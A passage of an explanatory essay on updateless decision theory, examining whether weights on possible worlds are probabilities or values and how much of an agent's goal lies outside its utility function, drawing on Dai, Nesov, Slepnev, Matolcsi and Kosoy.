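| 2 | Yes | 10 |
| 3 | Yes | 9 |

If the rule must give everyone the same definite instruction, "vote" is better than "stay at home", because it yields a social utility of 9 rather than 0. But if Cleo is an act utilitarian who expects Ana and Ben to vote, she stays at home, since that raises social utility from 9 to 10. If all three reason this way, nobody votes and social utility is 0. The same table of utilities therefore leads Cleo to vote if she evaluates rules and to stay at home if she evaluates only her own act.

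How much they differ depends on which rules are available. Under a rule where Ana and Ben vote and Cleo stays at home, social utility is 10, and no one can improve on it by acting alone. If the rule can't single people out by name but can have each person vote with probability *p*, social utility is 12(3*p*² − 2*p*³) − 3*p*, which reaches its maximum of about 9.06 at *p* ≈ 0.956. At that value, the chance that any one vote decides the result is exactly 1/12, so voting adds an average of 12 × 1/12 = 1 to social utility through its effect on the result and directly subtracts 1. Each voter is therefore indifferent between voting and staying at home, just as the driver is indifferent at his intersection when *p* = 2/3.

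The resemblance arises because the driver on two occasions, like the three voters, amounts to several decision-makers who share one payoff and can't coordinate once they are under way. Piccione and Rubinstein mention John Isbell's 1957 interpretation, in which a forgetful player is really an organisation whose members share the same interests and act on instructions drawn up in advance.

### Whose utility counts, and over what

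FDT agents can coordinate their votes without sharing a social utility function. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, ten agents can each spend $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1 million if all ten do. An FDT agent votes out of self-interest, because it expects the others to reason the same way and vote too. A rule utilitarian would also vote, so voting in this case doesn't show which of the two an agent is.

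They disagree if the measure is worth 7 to Ana, 7 to Ben and −2 to Cleo. The total benefit is still 12, so every number in the table stays the same, and "everyone votes" is still the best definite instruction to give all three. If Cleo is a rule utilitarian, she follows it and ends up with −3. If she is an FDT agent who cares only about her own payoff, she stays at home, because voting lowers her payoff by 1 and can only help to pass a measure that harms her.

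| Theory | What varies | Utility attaches to | Whose utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy choice in a one-player game | The player's strategy | One finished history | The player's |
| FDT | The output of the decision function, or a whole policy | One outcome | The agent's |
| Rule utilitarianism | The rule everyone follows | An outcome for society | Everyone's |
| UDT1.1 | The agent's policy | A vector with one history for each world | The agent's |

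All four rank plans by expected utility, and none needs a separate term for the plan itself. An agent following FDT or UDT can be selfish or altruistic, depending on what its utility function contains. Rule utilitarians use a social utility function, which by definition specifies whose welfare counts.

The third column shows a difference between UDT and the game-theoretic model that is unrelated to altruism. Piccione and Rubinstein's utility function assigns a value to each history separately, so a plan's value is always the probability-weighted sum of those values. Dai's U can express a preference for a painting to survive in at least one world, which such a sum can't.

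Piccione and Rubinstein also treat probabilities differently from Dai. In their model, the one-half chance that a fair coin lands heads is part of the player's beliefs, not the utility function. In Dai's weighted sum for separable preferences, that one-half is a coefficient inside U.

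## Whether the weights on possible worlds are probabilities or values

When Dai's agent faces a fair coin, the one-half in U looks like an ordinary probability, though U is an unusual place for one. It could equally measure how much the agent cares about what happens if the coin lands heads. We can't tell which it is from the agent's choices, because each weight affects the total only through its product with the utility of its world.

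### Different weights, the same choices

Suppose Dana and Eli are updateless agents who may meet Omega. Dana gives the heads and tails worlds equal weight and values a dollar equally in both. Eli gives the tails world nine times the weight of the heads world, but he values a dollar at 5 in the heads world and 5/9 in the tails world.

| | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on tails | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Utility of losing $100 on tails | −100 | −55.6 |
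| Weight on heads | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Utility of gaining $10,000 on heads | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Value of paying Omega | 4,950 | 4,950 |

They agree about every other policy too. If Dana's utility functions for the two worlds are u₁ and u₂, Eli's are (5/9)u₁ and 5u₂. Since 0.9 × (5/9)u₁ = 0.5u₁ and 0.1 × 5u₂ = 0.5u₂, his total always equals hers. One can replace any set of positive weights with any other in this way by dividing each world's utility by the factor that multiplied its weight. An agent that gives a world no weight behaves just like one that gives it a large weight but doesn't care what happens there.

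*Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, a LessWrong post, gives a more everyday example. April thinks that research on AI alignment has a 10% chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. Autumn puts the chance at 0.001% and the value of success at 100 trillion lives. Both get an expected value of 1 billion lives, so they fund the same research, although April changed her mind about a fact and Autumn changed her moral views.

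Side bets reveal April's and Autumn's probabilities only if a dollar is worth as much to each of them when the research works as when it fails. If it is, April should pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the research works, and Autumn should pay no more than a thousandth of a cent. Eli doesn't value dollars equally in his two worlds, and he and Dana would accept exactly the same bets on the coin.

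### State-dependent utility

Savage's theorem faces the same difficulty because, as Easwaran notes in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014), theorems of this kind derive probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences among acts. Savage's method would infer Dana's even odds from Eli's choices, because it treats an outcome as having the same utility in every state of the world. Without that convention, an observer can change the probabilities and adjust the utilities to fit the same choices. Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility.

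David Matolcsi runs into this problem in *Probabilities are not the right concept* when he tries to define probabilities as betting odds. Money is a poor prize for a bet on hyperinflation because the winner is paid when money is worth little. Suppose someone thinks hyperinflation has a 10% chance and would cut the value of a dollar by 99%. To him, $1 paid only if there is no hyperinflation is worth as much as $900 paid only if there is. An observer who assumed that a dollar is always worth the same would conclude that he puts the chance of hyperinflation at about 0.1%.

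Matolcsi therefore looks for a prize whose value doesn't depend on the event. He tries a piece of chocolate, but in cases like Sleeping Beauty its value depends on whether eating it twice and forgetting both times is twice as good. He then tries a happy planet that appears far away, where nothing on Earth affects it. This works for bets on rain or hyperinflation, but an extra planet may be worth less in a universe already full of life, so it is a poor prize for bets on how many alien civilisations exist. For a bet on whether we live in a simulation, it isn't clear whether the planet should appear inside or outside the simulation.

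Choosing the prize is even harder in UDT. In Savage's framework, the same outcome can occur in different states, but in Dai's separable sum, each utility function scores the histories of its own world-program. One must then decide which histories of different programs count as equally good before comparing the weights with ordinary probabilities. For counterfactual mugging, *Towards a New Decision Theory* scores both worlds by the agent's final balance in dollars. Given that choice, the two weights of 0.5 match the chances of a fair coin.

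### Preferences that do not split by world

So far, U has been a sum with one term for each world. In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009), Dai asks why preferences should be separable in this way. If an agent with separable preferences prefers A to B in one world when C happens in another, it must still prefer A to B when D happens in that other world instead.

A reader objected that someone who owns a Nintendo game would prefer a Nintendo, while someone who owns a PlayStation game would prefer a PlayStation. Dai replied that the console and the game are in the same world, so a single world's utility function can depend on how well they go together. The condition applies only to combinations of events in different worlds.

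An agent that wants equal amounts of something in two worlds does violate it. Write (0, 1) for none in world 1 and one unit in world 2. Suppose the agent is indifferent between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and prefers both to (0, 1) and (1, 0). If its preferences were separable, there would be weights and utility functions for which

w₁u₁(0) + w₂u₂(0) > w₁u₁(0) + w₂u₂(1)

because it prefers (0, 0) to (0, 1), and

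w₁u₁(1) + w₂u₂(1) > w₁u₁(1) + w₂u₂(0)

because it prefers (1, 1) to (1, 0). Adding the two inequalities puts the same four terms on each side, so the total would have to be greater than itself. No choice of weights and utility functions can therefore represent this agent's preferences.

Dai's own example is about wanting the worlds to differ. Someone offers the agent a clear box with an apple in it, a clear box with an orange, and an opaque box that costs a penny and holds one fruit or the other depending on a coin toss. An updateless agent might pay the penny because it wants an apple in one world and an orange in the other. Dai first thought that no ordinary expected-utility maximiser could have a reason to do this, but later corrected himself, since such an agent might prefer apples if the coin lands heads and oranges if it lands tails. If a second opaque box had the fruits swapped, though,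 such an agent couldn't prefer both opaque boxes to both clear ones, because adding up the inequalities gives the same contradiction as before.

These agents can still maximise expected utility. The one that wants equal amounts can give a utility of 1 to every vector with equal amounts and 0 to every other, then average these utilities using M's probabilities. But the worlds no longer have separate numbers that could be called their probabilities. Dai concluded that an agent with preferences like these can't be said to have a belief about which of the two worlds is real.

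### Sums and products of chocolate

Some preferences that look inseparable turn out to be separable as long as the agent is certain how each world will run. Suppose one agent wants the total amount of chocolate in two worlds to be as large as possible, while another cares about the product of the two amounts. The total is separable, with equal weights. The product is not a sum, but its logarithm is, since

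log(c₁ × c₂) = log c₁ + log c₂

and a larger product always has a larger logarithm. As long as there is some chocolate in both worlds, the sum of the logarithms puts all the possible pairs in the same order as the product does. An agent that knew exactly how both world-programs would run under each policy could use either and choose the same policy.

If the agent is uncertain, the two can come apart. Suppose its policy leads to one of two vectors, and M gives each of them a probability of one-half:

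| Equally likely vectors | Expected total | Expected product | Expected sum of logarithms (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) or (2, 2) | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| (1, 2) or (2, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Under both policies, each world has an even chance of getting one bar or two. The policies differ only in whether the two worlds get the same amount. An agent with separable preferences would be indifferent between them, because it evaluates each world's chances separately and then adds the results. An agent that maximises the expected product prefers the policy that gives both worlds the same amount, so its preferences are not separable under uncertainty.

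### Two kinds of weight

The chocolate example comes from an argument between two commenters on LessWrong in February 2011. One said that UDT still keeps the probability distribution over possible worlds separate from the utility function. The other said that in Dai's formalism it is "all one giant object", which need not divide into probabilities and utilities. Both could cite Dai's post, which defines U on whole vectors of histories but gets the probabilities of those vectors from the mathematical intuition.

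The two commenters used "possible world" for different things. The commenter who saw one object took the possible worlds to be the world-programs on the agent's list, and U includes the weights on those programs. He regarded M's probabilities as part of the solution to a decision problem, not part of its statement. The commenter who saw two objects thought it more natural to compare possible worlds with execution histories, the different ways the programs might run. M supplies the probabilities of those histories, and U does not include them.

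Dai's program for counterfactual mugging uses both values and probabilities. *Towards a New Decision Theory* writes the two weights of 0.5 into the agent's goal, which is to maximise half its utility in one world plus half its utility in the other. Omega's accuracy isn't written in, so the agent has to estimate it by examining the subroutine that makes Omega's prediction.

We can't move that estimate into U. If Omega is right with probability *p*, it pays out in the heads world with probability *p* when the agent's policy is to pay and 1 − *p* when its policy is to refuse. U assigns a history the same utility whichever policy led to it, so only M can represent this difference in probability.

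Some of M's probabilities don't depend on the policy, and those are harder to tell apart from weights. Suppose that instead of tossing a coin, Omega checks whether some distant digit of π is odd. The agent can describe this with a single world-program that calculates the digit. The agent can't calculate the digit itself, so M assigns odd and even a probability of one-half each. Paying is still worth $4,950, but now both probabilities come from M. One could rescale them against the utilities, just as Eli's weights were rescaled against Dana's, without changing the agent's choices.

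The two halves still differ from the weights on the coin, because M is estimating something with a right answer. The agent could work out the digit with more computing time, but no calculation would show that 0.3 is the right weight for the heads world. The agent can also want equal amounts in the heads and tails worlds, since U takes a history from each. The program that calculates the digit has only one history, so U can't compare the odd case with the even one unless that history contains a record of both.

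Dai drew a similar line in 2009, when he wrote that an agent using UDT has beliefs about mathematical facts but doesn't need any about empirical ones. He agreed with a commenter that UDT could have its own way of dividing beliefs from values, though it would be very different from the usual one. On this view, "the coin probably landed heads" expresses part of what the agent wants, while "Omega's program probably predicts me correctly" is a belief.

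Even this division depends partly on how one describes the agent. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* reports an observation by Vladimir Nesov that two probability functions can represent the same preferences as a probability function and a utility function, and that one can then mix the two until it is unclear which represents the beliefs. Suppose an agent values three outcomes at 0, 1 and 3. It prefers an even gamble between the worst and the best, worth 1.5, to the middle outcome for certain. We could instead say that it values them at 0, 0.5 and 0.75 and thinks the best outcome of the gamble is 80% likely. The gamble is then worth 0.6 and the middle outcome 0.5, so the agent makes the same choice. More generally, if the original description gives the best outcome of such a gamble probability *p*, the new one can give it 4*p*/(1 + 3*p*), and the choices will always match.

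But the new description makes the agent's beliefs depend on the stakes. If a fair coin decides the gamble, the agent must think heads is 80% likely when heads wins and tails is 80% likely when tails wins. The original description lets the agent keep the same belief about the coin whatever the stakes. That is a reason to prefer the original, although the agent's choices fit both descriptions.

### Weights as degrees of caring

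In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai considers four things the weights on possible worlds might mean. Perhaps only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is. Perhaps all the worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one I am in. The worlds might also be real to different degrees, with the weights measuring how real each one is. Or all of them might be real, and the weights might express how much I care about each.

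Dai's difficulty with all four is that the weights seem arbitrary. They are supposed to represent total ignorance, before the agent has observed anything, but any particular set of weights contains information that must have come from somewhere. One popular choice gives more weight to worlds that shorter computer programs can generate. But which programs are short depends on the programming language, and total ignorance doesn't favour one language over another.

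He leans towards caring because it tolerates arbitrariness best. People don't usually have to justify caring about one thing more than another, while a belief that favours one world for no reason looks like a mistake. He also mentions a drawback. Choosing a prior becomes one more unsolved problem about values, and it may stay unsolved.

A later LessWrong post, *What does probability really mean*, describes this idea as an interpretation that many people on the site seem to prefer, although the writer has reservations. In 2025 Abram Demski, a decision theorist who has proposed changes to UDT, observed that preferences already depend on both probabilities and utilities in standard decision theory. He thought UDT blurs the line between them further, because its probabilities feel more like a "caring measure" of how much the agent cares about what happens in each possible branch.

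Whether the weights are probabilities or values matters when somebody else wants to act on the agent's behalf, even though the agent's choices are the same either way. Dai's example is Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what an ideal humanity would want. The AI would correct people's mistaken beliefs but treat their values with much more respect. It should therefore change Eli's weight of 0.9 on tails to 0.5 if the weight is a belief about a fair coin, but leave it alone if it expresses how much he cares about the tails world. Correcting the weight while keeping Eli's utilities of 5 and 5/9 would give him preferences he never had. A reader suggested that the choice of representation is uninteresting because it doesn't affect behaviour, and Dai answered that this would then be an argument against Yudkowsky's proposal.

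Dai also suggested why people might keep probabilities and values separate even if their preferences don't require it. An agent with one probability function and one utility function only has to update the probabilities, while an agent with two probability functions would have to update both. People who share a prior can also tell each other their conclusions without sharing all their evidence. He thought evolution might therefore have favoured a common prior, with differences between people expressed as far as possible in their utility functions. Eli could truthfully say that tails has a weight of 0.9, but nobody could use this without also knowing how he values a dollar in each world.

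### Evidence, wishful thinking and taste

A reader of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* thought the caring view would make the difference between a creationist and an atheist a matter of taste. He asked why he shouldn't choose a prior under which everything turns out the way he wants. Dai replied that thinking something doesn't make it so, and that the right decisions still follow lawfully from the weights an agent has. People do care about worlds where things go badly, so they don't adopt a wishful prior, just as they don't rewrite their utility functions to make everything infinitely good.

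Dai then asked the reader to imagine a conclusive argument that all possible worlds are real. Would he put all his money into lottery tickets, for the sake of the worlds where they win? Dai suggested that if the reader would go on as before, he must already care more about simple worlds. The reader thought this was a good point but wasn't fully persuaded. He remembered that wishful thinking had failed when he tried it at a younger age, and he took this as evidence about the kind of world he lives in.

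Matolcsi illustrates the same objection with a friend who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. Most people wouldn't treat this as a matter of taste, like a preference for vanilla ice cream. Matolcsi has looked into many rooms without finding Bigfoot, and has read about other people not finding him either. These observations seem to count against the friend's 50% estimate, but no amount of such evidence could show that a preference for vanilla is wrong.

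An updateless agent can take account of the empty rooms without changing its weights, just as Dai's urn agent did with the balls it had seen. Worlds where Bigfoot turns up in half of all rooms rarely produce a long run of empty ones, so the agent's response to such a run has little effect on those worlds. Unless it cares enormously about the few exceptions, its best policy is to walk into the next room without worrying. An agent that has watched a coin land heads half the time can rely on that frequency for the same reason, even if its original weights only expressed how much it cared about each world.

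This doesn't help with a world where every room so far has been empty and Bigfoot is waiting in the next one. That world fits everything the friend has seen as well as a world with no Bigfoot does. If the two started with equal weight, an ordinary Bayesian would still give them equal probability after updating, and an updateless agent would prepare for Bigfoot just as thoroughly. Matolcsi would like to say the simpler world deserves more weight, but he admits the one with Bigfoot in the next room has a very short description in some contrived programming language.

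So both views need something besides evidence to explain what is wrong with the friend. If the weights are beliefs, he has an unreasonable prior. If they are degrees of caring, he isn't mistaken about any fact, but cares far more than most people about one peculiar world. Dai would leave the choice of weights to moral philosophy, along with the utility function, so Dai could still criticise the friend for caring about the wrong things. The comparison with ice cream works only if there are no reasons for or against an ultimate value.

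In a 2024 discussion, Dai himself wrote that he wasn't sure priors are merely subjective, and that working out what they are and what they should contain is part of the overall project of philosophy. If priors are not merely subjective, an updateless agent could start with the wrong weights. It would then keep using them whatever it observed, unless its designers adopted something like the proposals collected under LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which let an agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

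## The utility function as one part of a goal specification

An updateless agent never revises its world weights in the light of what it sees, whatever those weights express. The wide reading starts from this fact. Its case rests on three premises about how such an agent works and one about what a goal is:

1. Which policy is best depends on the function that scores histories, the weights on the worlds and the list of world-programs, all taken together.
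2. A change to any of these can change what the agent pursues.
3. No observation revises any of them.
4. Whatever directs an agent's choices without answering to observation is part of its goal.

If all four are true, the function that scores histories is only one part of the goal.

Take an agent facing counterfactual mugging that values dollars and gives heads and tails equal weight. It pays Omega, but a programmer who wanted it to keep its $100 could make any one of three edits:

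| Part edited | New setting | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 |
| Scores | Any gain over $50 counts as $50 | 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 = −25 |
| Weights | 0.005 on heads, 0.995 on tails | 0.005 × 10,000 − 0.995 × 100 = −49.5 |
| List of worlds | No heads world | −0.5 × 100 = −50 |

Nothing the agent later observes would undo any of these edits. One commenter under Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) explained that an agent prepares plans conditional on observations, so what it observes affects how a plan plays out but isn't a criterion for choosing the plan. Another commenter thought a prior over states of the world was "rather clearly part of the agent".

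The fourth premise relies on an everyday difference between believing and wanting. Someone who believes a shop is open stops believing it when she finds the shop shut, but someone who wants it to be open may still want that. The updateless agent's weight on heads behaves like the want, because the agent keeps that weight after seeing tails.

### Utility as the output of a fixed program

Nesov developed the fullest version of the wide reading from a small model by Vladimir Slepnev. In Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), the agent and its world are deterministic programs called agent() and world(). The world program runs agent() as a subroutine and returns the utility as a number. Slepnev called the world program utility() when he first described the model in an email.

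The agent can read the source code of both world() and agent(), and it tries to maximize the number world() returns. For Newcomb's problem, world() puts 1,000 in the open box. It runs agent() to predict the choice, and puts 1,000,000 in the closed box unless agent() returns 2, the choice to take both boxes. It then runs agent() again to get the actual choice and returns the agent's total winnings.

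To decide, the agent looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent() returns A, then world() returns U". When it stops searching, it takes the statement with the highest U and returns the A that goes with it. Here it finds two short proofs:

- If agent() returns 1, then world() returns 1,000,000.
- If agent() returns 2, then world() returns 1,000.

It therefore returns 1 and takes only the closed box.

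The statement about taking both boxes has a false premise, since a deterministic agent that returns 1 could not have returned anything else. A false premise implies everything, including that taking both boxes yields a billion, but an agent with consistent axioms can't find a proof of this, so each action seems to have one definite consequence. If the agent did find such a proof, it would return 2 to get the billion, which would make the premise true. The program world() would then have to return both 1,000 and a billion, so the agent's axioms would be inconsistent.

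In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov points out that world() takes no input, so its code alone determines its output. The agent can still influence that output through its decision, because it doesn't yet know what it will do. Nesov then changes the model so that a separate program, agent2(), makes the prediction. This program always gives the same answer as agent(), but its code may look completely different. An agent that considered only the places where its own code appears would hold the prediction fixed and take both boxes, as a causal agent does.

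Nesov concludes that the statement of a decision problem shouldn't specify how the outcome depends on the action, and that the agent should work this out from the code. The problem also doesn't need to give a utility for anything except the actual environment, because the apparent values of the alternatives follow from the agent's proofs.

A reader of Slepnev's post thought a function would capture a preference better than a program, since many programs compute the same function. The reply was that world() computes a single number, and that the program's definition of the number matters rather than its value. For example, the Newcomb program returns 1,000,000 if the agent takes one box. A program that simply prints 1,000,000 gives the same number but specifies a different goal, because an agent trying to maximise its output would have no reason to take one box rather than two.

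The same reader noticed that an agent with limited time might therefore prove useful facts about one program but not about another that gives the same result for every choice. Two equivalent ways of writing down a goal can thus lead the agent to act differently.

### Preference as a definition

In October 2010, Nesov replaced the program with a set of axioms. One group of axioms defines a constant A, the action the agent actually takes. Another defines a constant U, the utility that actually results. Nesov calls the definition of U the agent's preference. The agent can't read the values of A and U directly, but it can look for proofs that connect them.

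For counterfactual mugging with an infallible Omega, the definition of U might be

U = 0.5 × H + 0.5 × T

H is 10,000 if Omega's prediction program returns "pay" and 0 if it returns "refuse". T is −100 if the program that answers Omega returns "pay" and 0 if it returns "refuse". Once the agent has proved that both programs return A, it can derive two more statements:

- If A = pay, then U = 4,950.
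- If A = refuse, then U = 0.

It therefore pays.

Nesov introduces a utility function only at this point, defining it as a function F for which the agent can prove that F(A) = U and can prove a definite value of F for every possible action. Here F(pay) = 4,950 and F(refuse) = 0. The agent can't also find a utility function that gives 7,000 for paying, because A = pay would then imply both U = 4,950 and U = 7,000. As in Slepnev's model, this contradiction would let the agent prove any claim about the results of paying.

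F takes an action as its input, or a whole policy if the agent's only action is to adopt a policy. It therefore corresponds to the expected utility EU(f) in McAllister's notation, not to the function that scores histories. Nesov derives possible worlds in a similar way, as the outcomes that appear in the statements the agent has proved. A programmer has to supply both the worlds and the function that scores them in Dai's formalism, but only the definition of U in Nesov's.

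This goes further than the argument from four premises, in which the scores, the weights and the list of worlds are separate parts of the goal. Nesov combines them in a single definition. The 0.5 and the 10,000 are both in the same formula, which doesn't mark either one as a belief or a desire. Eli's weights of 0.1 and 0.9, with his rescaled payoffs, would give the same F.

Nesov also allows definitions of U that no program could compute. A logical definition can specify a goal about something that can't conveniently be described as a program's behaviour. One reader discussing this idea worried that preferences about abstractions would add all the problems of the philosophy of mathematics to those of ethics.

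### Paperclips in an unknown physics

A designer who wants an updateless agent to make paperclips still has to define the utility function. Dai's formalism requires a utility function over the histories of world-programs, but nobody knows which program describes our physics. Even if the designer had the right program, its history might consist of particles or quantum fields, and the designer would need a rule for finding paperclips in it.

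Slepnev's *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (2011) proposes to solve the problem by rewarding changes in the universal prior, a probability distribution over all finite bit strings that gives more probability to strings that short programs produce. The prior's definition refers to every possible program, including any that describes our universe, so what happens in our universe has some effect on the probabilities. An agent that can work out how its action affects world() might also be able to work out how its action affects the prior.

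The designer would choose a string that describes the shape of a paperclip and tell the agent to maximise the probability of that string under the universal prior. This goal mentions only mathematical objects, so the designer needs no theory of physics. Slepnev expects an AI with this goal to find our universe among the programs in the prior, notice itself running there, and rebuild the world so that it looks like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible.

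He gives a second example, in which the agent keeps a balance between paperclips and staples by making the difference between the probabilities of their two strings as small as possible. Imagine a simplified prior with only two programs, each with a weight of one half, which each print one of the strings:

| Program 1 prints | Program 2 prints | Difference between the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
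| Paperclip | Paperclip | 1 |
| Paperclip | Staple | 0 |
| Staple | Paperclip | 0 |
| Staple | Staple | 1 |

Whether a paperclip is better in program 1 depends on what program 2 prints, so these preferences aren't separable. Slepnev suggests thinking of the agent as choosing among several possible universal priors. On that description, the probabilities are part of what the agent is trying to bring about, so it is hard to regard them as beliefs it merely uses.

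The proposal may not solve the translation problem, though. A commenter objected that a description of the quantum wave function of a computer's memory looks nothing like the paperclip string stored there. Someone answered that a fairly short program can turn one into the other. Another commenter doubted this, and suspected that instructions for finding and reading the memory could often take more data than the universe and the string together. He suggested running a computer built inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and then trying to extract its memory with an ordinary file editor.

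If that doubt is justified, the agent might have an easier way to raise the string's probability than making anything we would call a paperclip. Slepnev worried instead that the idea might work, and that well-meaning people could then use it to maximise some description of happiness in the human brain, losing many other human values.

*ambient control of the arithmetical hierarchy*, a reply to Slepnev, describes a similar agent that influences the digits of Chaitin's constant, a number that encodes which programs eventually halt. This example shows how different such a goal can be from any list of physical worlds.

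### A preference for gliders in every universe

Vanessa Kosoy's *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* addresses translation more directly by building a utility function that applies to every universe an agent could conceive of. Kosoy represents each universe as an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, and weights the sequences with a version of the universal prior. An updateless agent maximises the expectation of its utility under these weights.

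Kosoy's main example is an agent that lives in the Game of Life and wants gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. The agent's original utility function counts the gliders at each moment within the region the agent can affect, and gives later moments less weight. This function is defined only for Game of Life universes.

To extend it, Kosoy chooses a code that turns every possible history of the grid into a binary sequence, including histories that break the rules. The new utility function decodes a sequence back into a grid, rewards gliders in the cells that follow the rules, and subtracts a penalty for the cells that don't. The agent now looks for a Game of Life anywhere one might occur, instead of assuming that its own universe is one.

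Suppose a Game of Life is running on a computer in our universe. A program that generates our universe, followed by a short program that extracts the cells from the computer, produces a sequence with gliders in it. Because the combined program isn't much longer than the one for our universe alone, the sequence gets a substantial weight and the agent cares about those gliders. The simpler they are to extract, the more it cares.

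Kosoy thinks a utility function for human preferences could have the same form, with the Game of Life replaced by the model of people and their emotions that humans are born with or acquire in early childhood. An agent with this function would care about anything that has a simple decoding into that model. This would include biological humans and probably accurate computer emulations of their brains.

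The choice of code is partly arbitrary. Changing it multiplies the weights by a factor of up to roughly 2ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that translates between the codes. A commenter pointed out that this factor is large. Even a 20-bit translation allows a factor of about a million. In ordinary prediction the harm is limited, because the factor can cause at most about K errors before the evidence corrects it, but evidence does not correct a utility function. The commenter added that one could design a code under which the agent cared only about universes with some silly property, and that property would then in effect be its utility function.

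Kosoy replied that the choice of programming language for the universal prior has an equally large effect, and called it "as arbitrary (agent-dependent) as the choice of utility function". Kosoy also suggested that one could treat only the product of the weights and the utilities as meaningful. This supports the wide reading's third premise, since the commenter's complaint was that no observation could correct the weights.

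How much the agent cares about the future also depends on both its utility function and its prior. Suppose its utility function multiplies the value of a glider by 0.9 for every step of delay, so that a glider at step 1,000 counts for about 10⁻⁴⁶ as much as one at the start. For each universe, the prior also contains a copy that starts at the original's step 1,000. If skipping those steps adds 20 bits to the program, the copy has about a millionth of the original's weight, and the later glider appears at the copy's start. The agent therefore cares about the later glider roughly a millionth as much as the first one, which is vastly more than the utility function alone would suggest.

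### Calculation also directs choice

The fourth premise seems too broad, because it would count the mathematical intuition, M, as part of the goal. In UDT1.1, M affects which policy the agent picks and takes no observation as input, so it meets the premise's conditions. But if two agents want the same thing and one misjudges a digit of π, they disagree about arithmetic and could settle it with a longer calculation.

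A defender of the wide reading can reply by redefining a goal as whatever directs choice and can't be corrected by observation or calculation. This definition excludes M's estimate of the digit, which calculation can correct, but not the weight on heads or the score of a history.

The amendment works well when the agent can prove what it needs. It is less secure when M has to guess, as a comment under Slepnev's post showed. Suppose world() returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1, and 5 otherwise. Now give the agent an M that is 99% confident of two statements:

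- If agent() returns 1, then world() returns 1.
- If agent() returns 2, then world() returns 5.

The agent compares the two and returns 2, so world() returns 5. Both statements are true, the one about returning 2 because it describes what happened and the one about returning 1 because its premise is false. This M did not assign high confidence to anything false, but it led the agent to get 995 less than it could have.

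We can still say what is wrong with it. One can easily prove from the code of world() that returning 1 leads to 1,000, so a good M should favour that statement whatever the agent ends up doing. M should therefore be judged by what one can prove, not only by what turns out to be true. Nobody in the discussion had such a standard for questions the agent can't settle by proof. One participant thought that a provably reliable M would need far too many assumptions about its good behaviour. On such questions, it may be unclear whether a peculiar M is making a mistake or has something like a preference built into it.

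### A goal that includes everything

Even the amended premise is broad enough to cover the maximum proof length in Slepnev's agent and the order in which UDT1.1 lists policies. Both settings can direct an agent's choices, and no observation or calculation can show either to be right or wrong. If they counted as goals too, saying that an agent pursues its goal would mean little more than saying that it runs its program.

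The wide reading can avoid this by including only the settings that change which policy is best, and leaving out those that only change which policy the agent finds. Suppose Slepnev's agent has such a low limit on proofs that it finds the proof about taking both boxes but misses the one about taking only the closed box. It takes both boxes and gets 1,000. The program world() hasn't changed, and one can still prove from it that taking only the closed box leads to 1,000,000, so the agent has failed by its own standard. But if a programmer lowers the weight on heads to 0.005, refusing Omega becomes the best policy by the agent's own standard. The weight is therefore part of the goal specification, while the limit on proofs and the order of the policies are part of how the agent reasons.

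An ordinary Bayesian's prior poses a harder problem, because updating changes the probabilities the Bayesian acts on but not the prior they come from. Matolcsi's friend, for example, may expect Bigfoot in the next room purely because of his prior. By the standard of the fourth premise, part of his prior looks like a goal even though he updates.

A supporter of the wide reading could accept this, or could point to a difference in how long the weights matter. Once the friend opens the door and sees no Bigfoot, he stops considering the world with Bigfoot in that room. In counterfactual mugging, the heads world still affects the updateless agent's choice after the agent learns that the coin fell tails. This seems to be a difference of degree, since an ordinary Bayesian may never observe anything that separates two particular worlds. So the argument supports grouping an updateless agent's weights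 with its goals more strongly than it supports doing the same for everyone's prior.

It also gives no reason to stop distinguishing the parts. A designer who wanted the agent in counterfactual mugging to collect stamps instead of dollars would rewrite H and T and keep the two weights of 0.5. A designer who learned that the coin was biased would probably change the weights and keep H and T. Nesov's single definition permits both edits, but whoever makes them has to know which part to change.

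### Comparing decision theories with the goal held fixed

A defender of the narrow reading can object that we compare decision theories by giving them the same utility function. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent and an FDT agent both want money, and the FDT agent gets more. If each agent's goal also included everything that made it choose differently from the other, both would be doing well by the standard of their own goals, and neither could be wrong. This is the same worry as Joyce's, that decision theories are not competing theories of value.

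Slepnev's model seems to allow us to compare different agents. A commenter asked how, since in the model the meaning of "what would happen if I did X" is so closely tied to the algorithm that makes the decision. By contrast, in a task like finding the shortest route through a set of cities, each route has the same length whatever program is looking for it. The reply was that we can see where world() ends and agent() begins, even if the agent can't, so we can put different versions of agent() into the same world() and see what number world() returns.

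*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* tries to locate the disagreement in the same way. It divides an agent's reasoning into modules, including one that tries to run programs and one that looks for proofs that two programs give the same output. Causal and updateless agents can then share a world program and differ only in how they reason about it.

Comparing agents this way is harder when the world contains a separate predictor. Suppose agent2() returns 1 because it was written to match an agent that takes one box. If we replace only agent() with a causal agent, the new agent takes both boxes and gets 1,001,000. The comparison is unfair because the prediction was about a different agent. To fix it, we would also have to replace agent2(), which means specifying which parts of the world depend on the agent. Nesov deliberately left that information out of the problem. A fixed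 program can therefore define one agent's goal, but it isn't enough for comparing agents.

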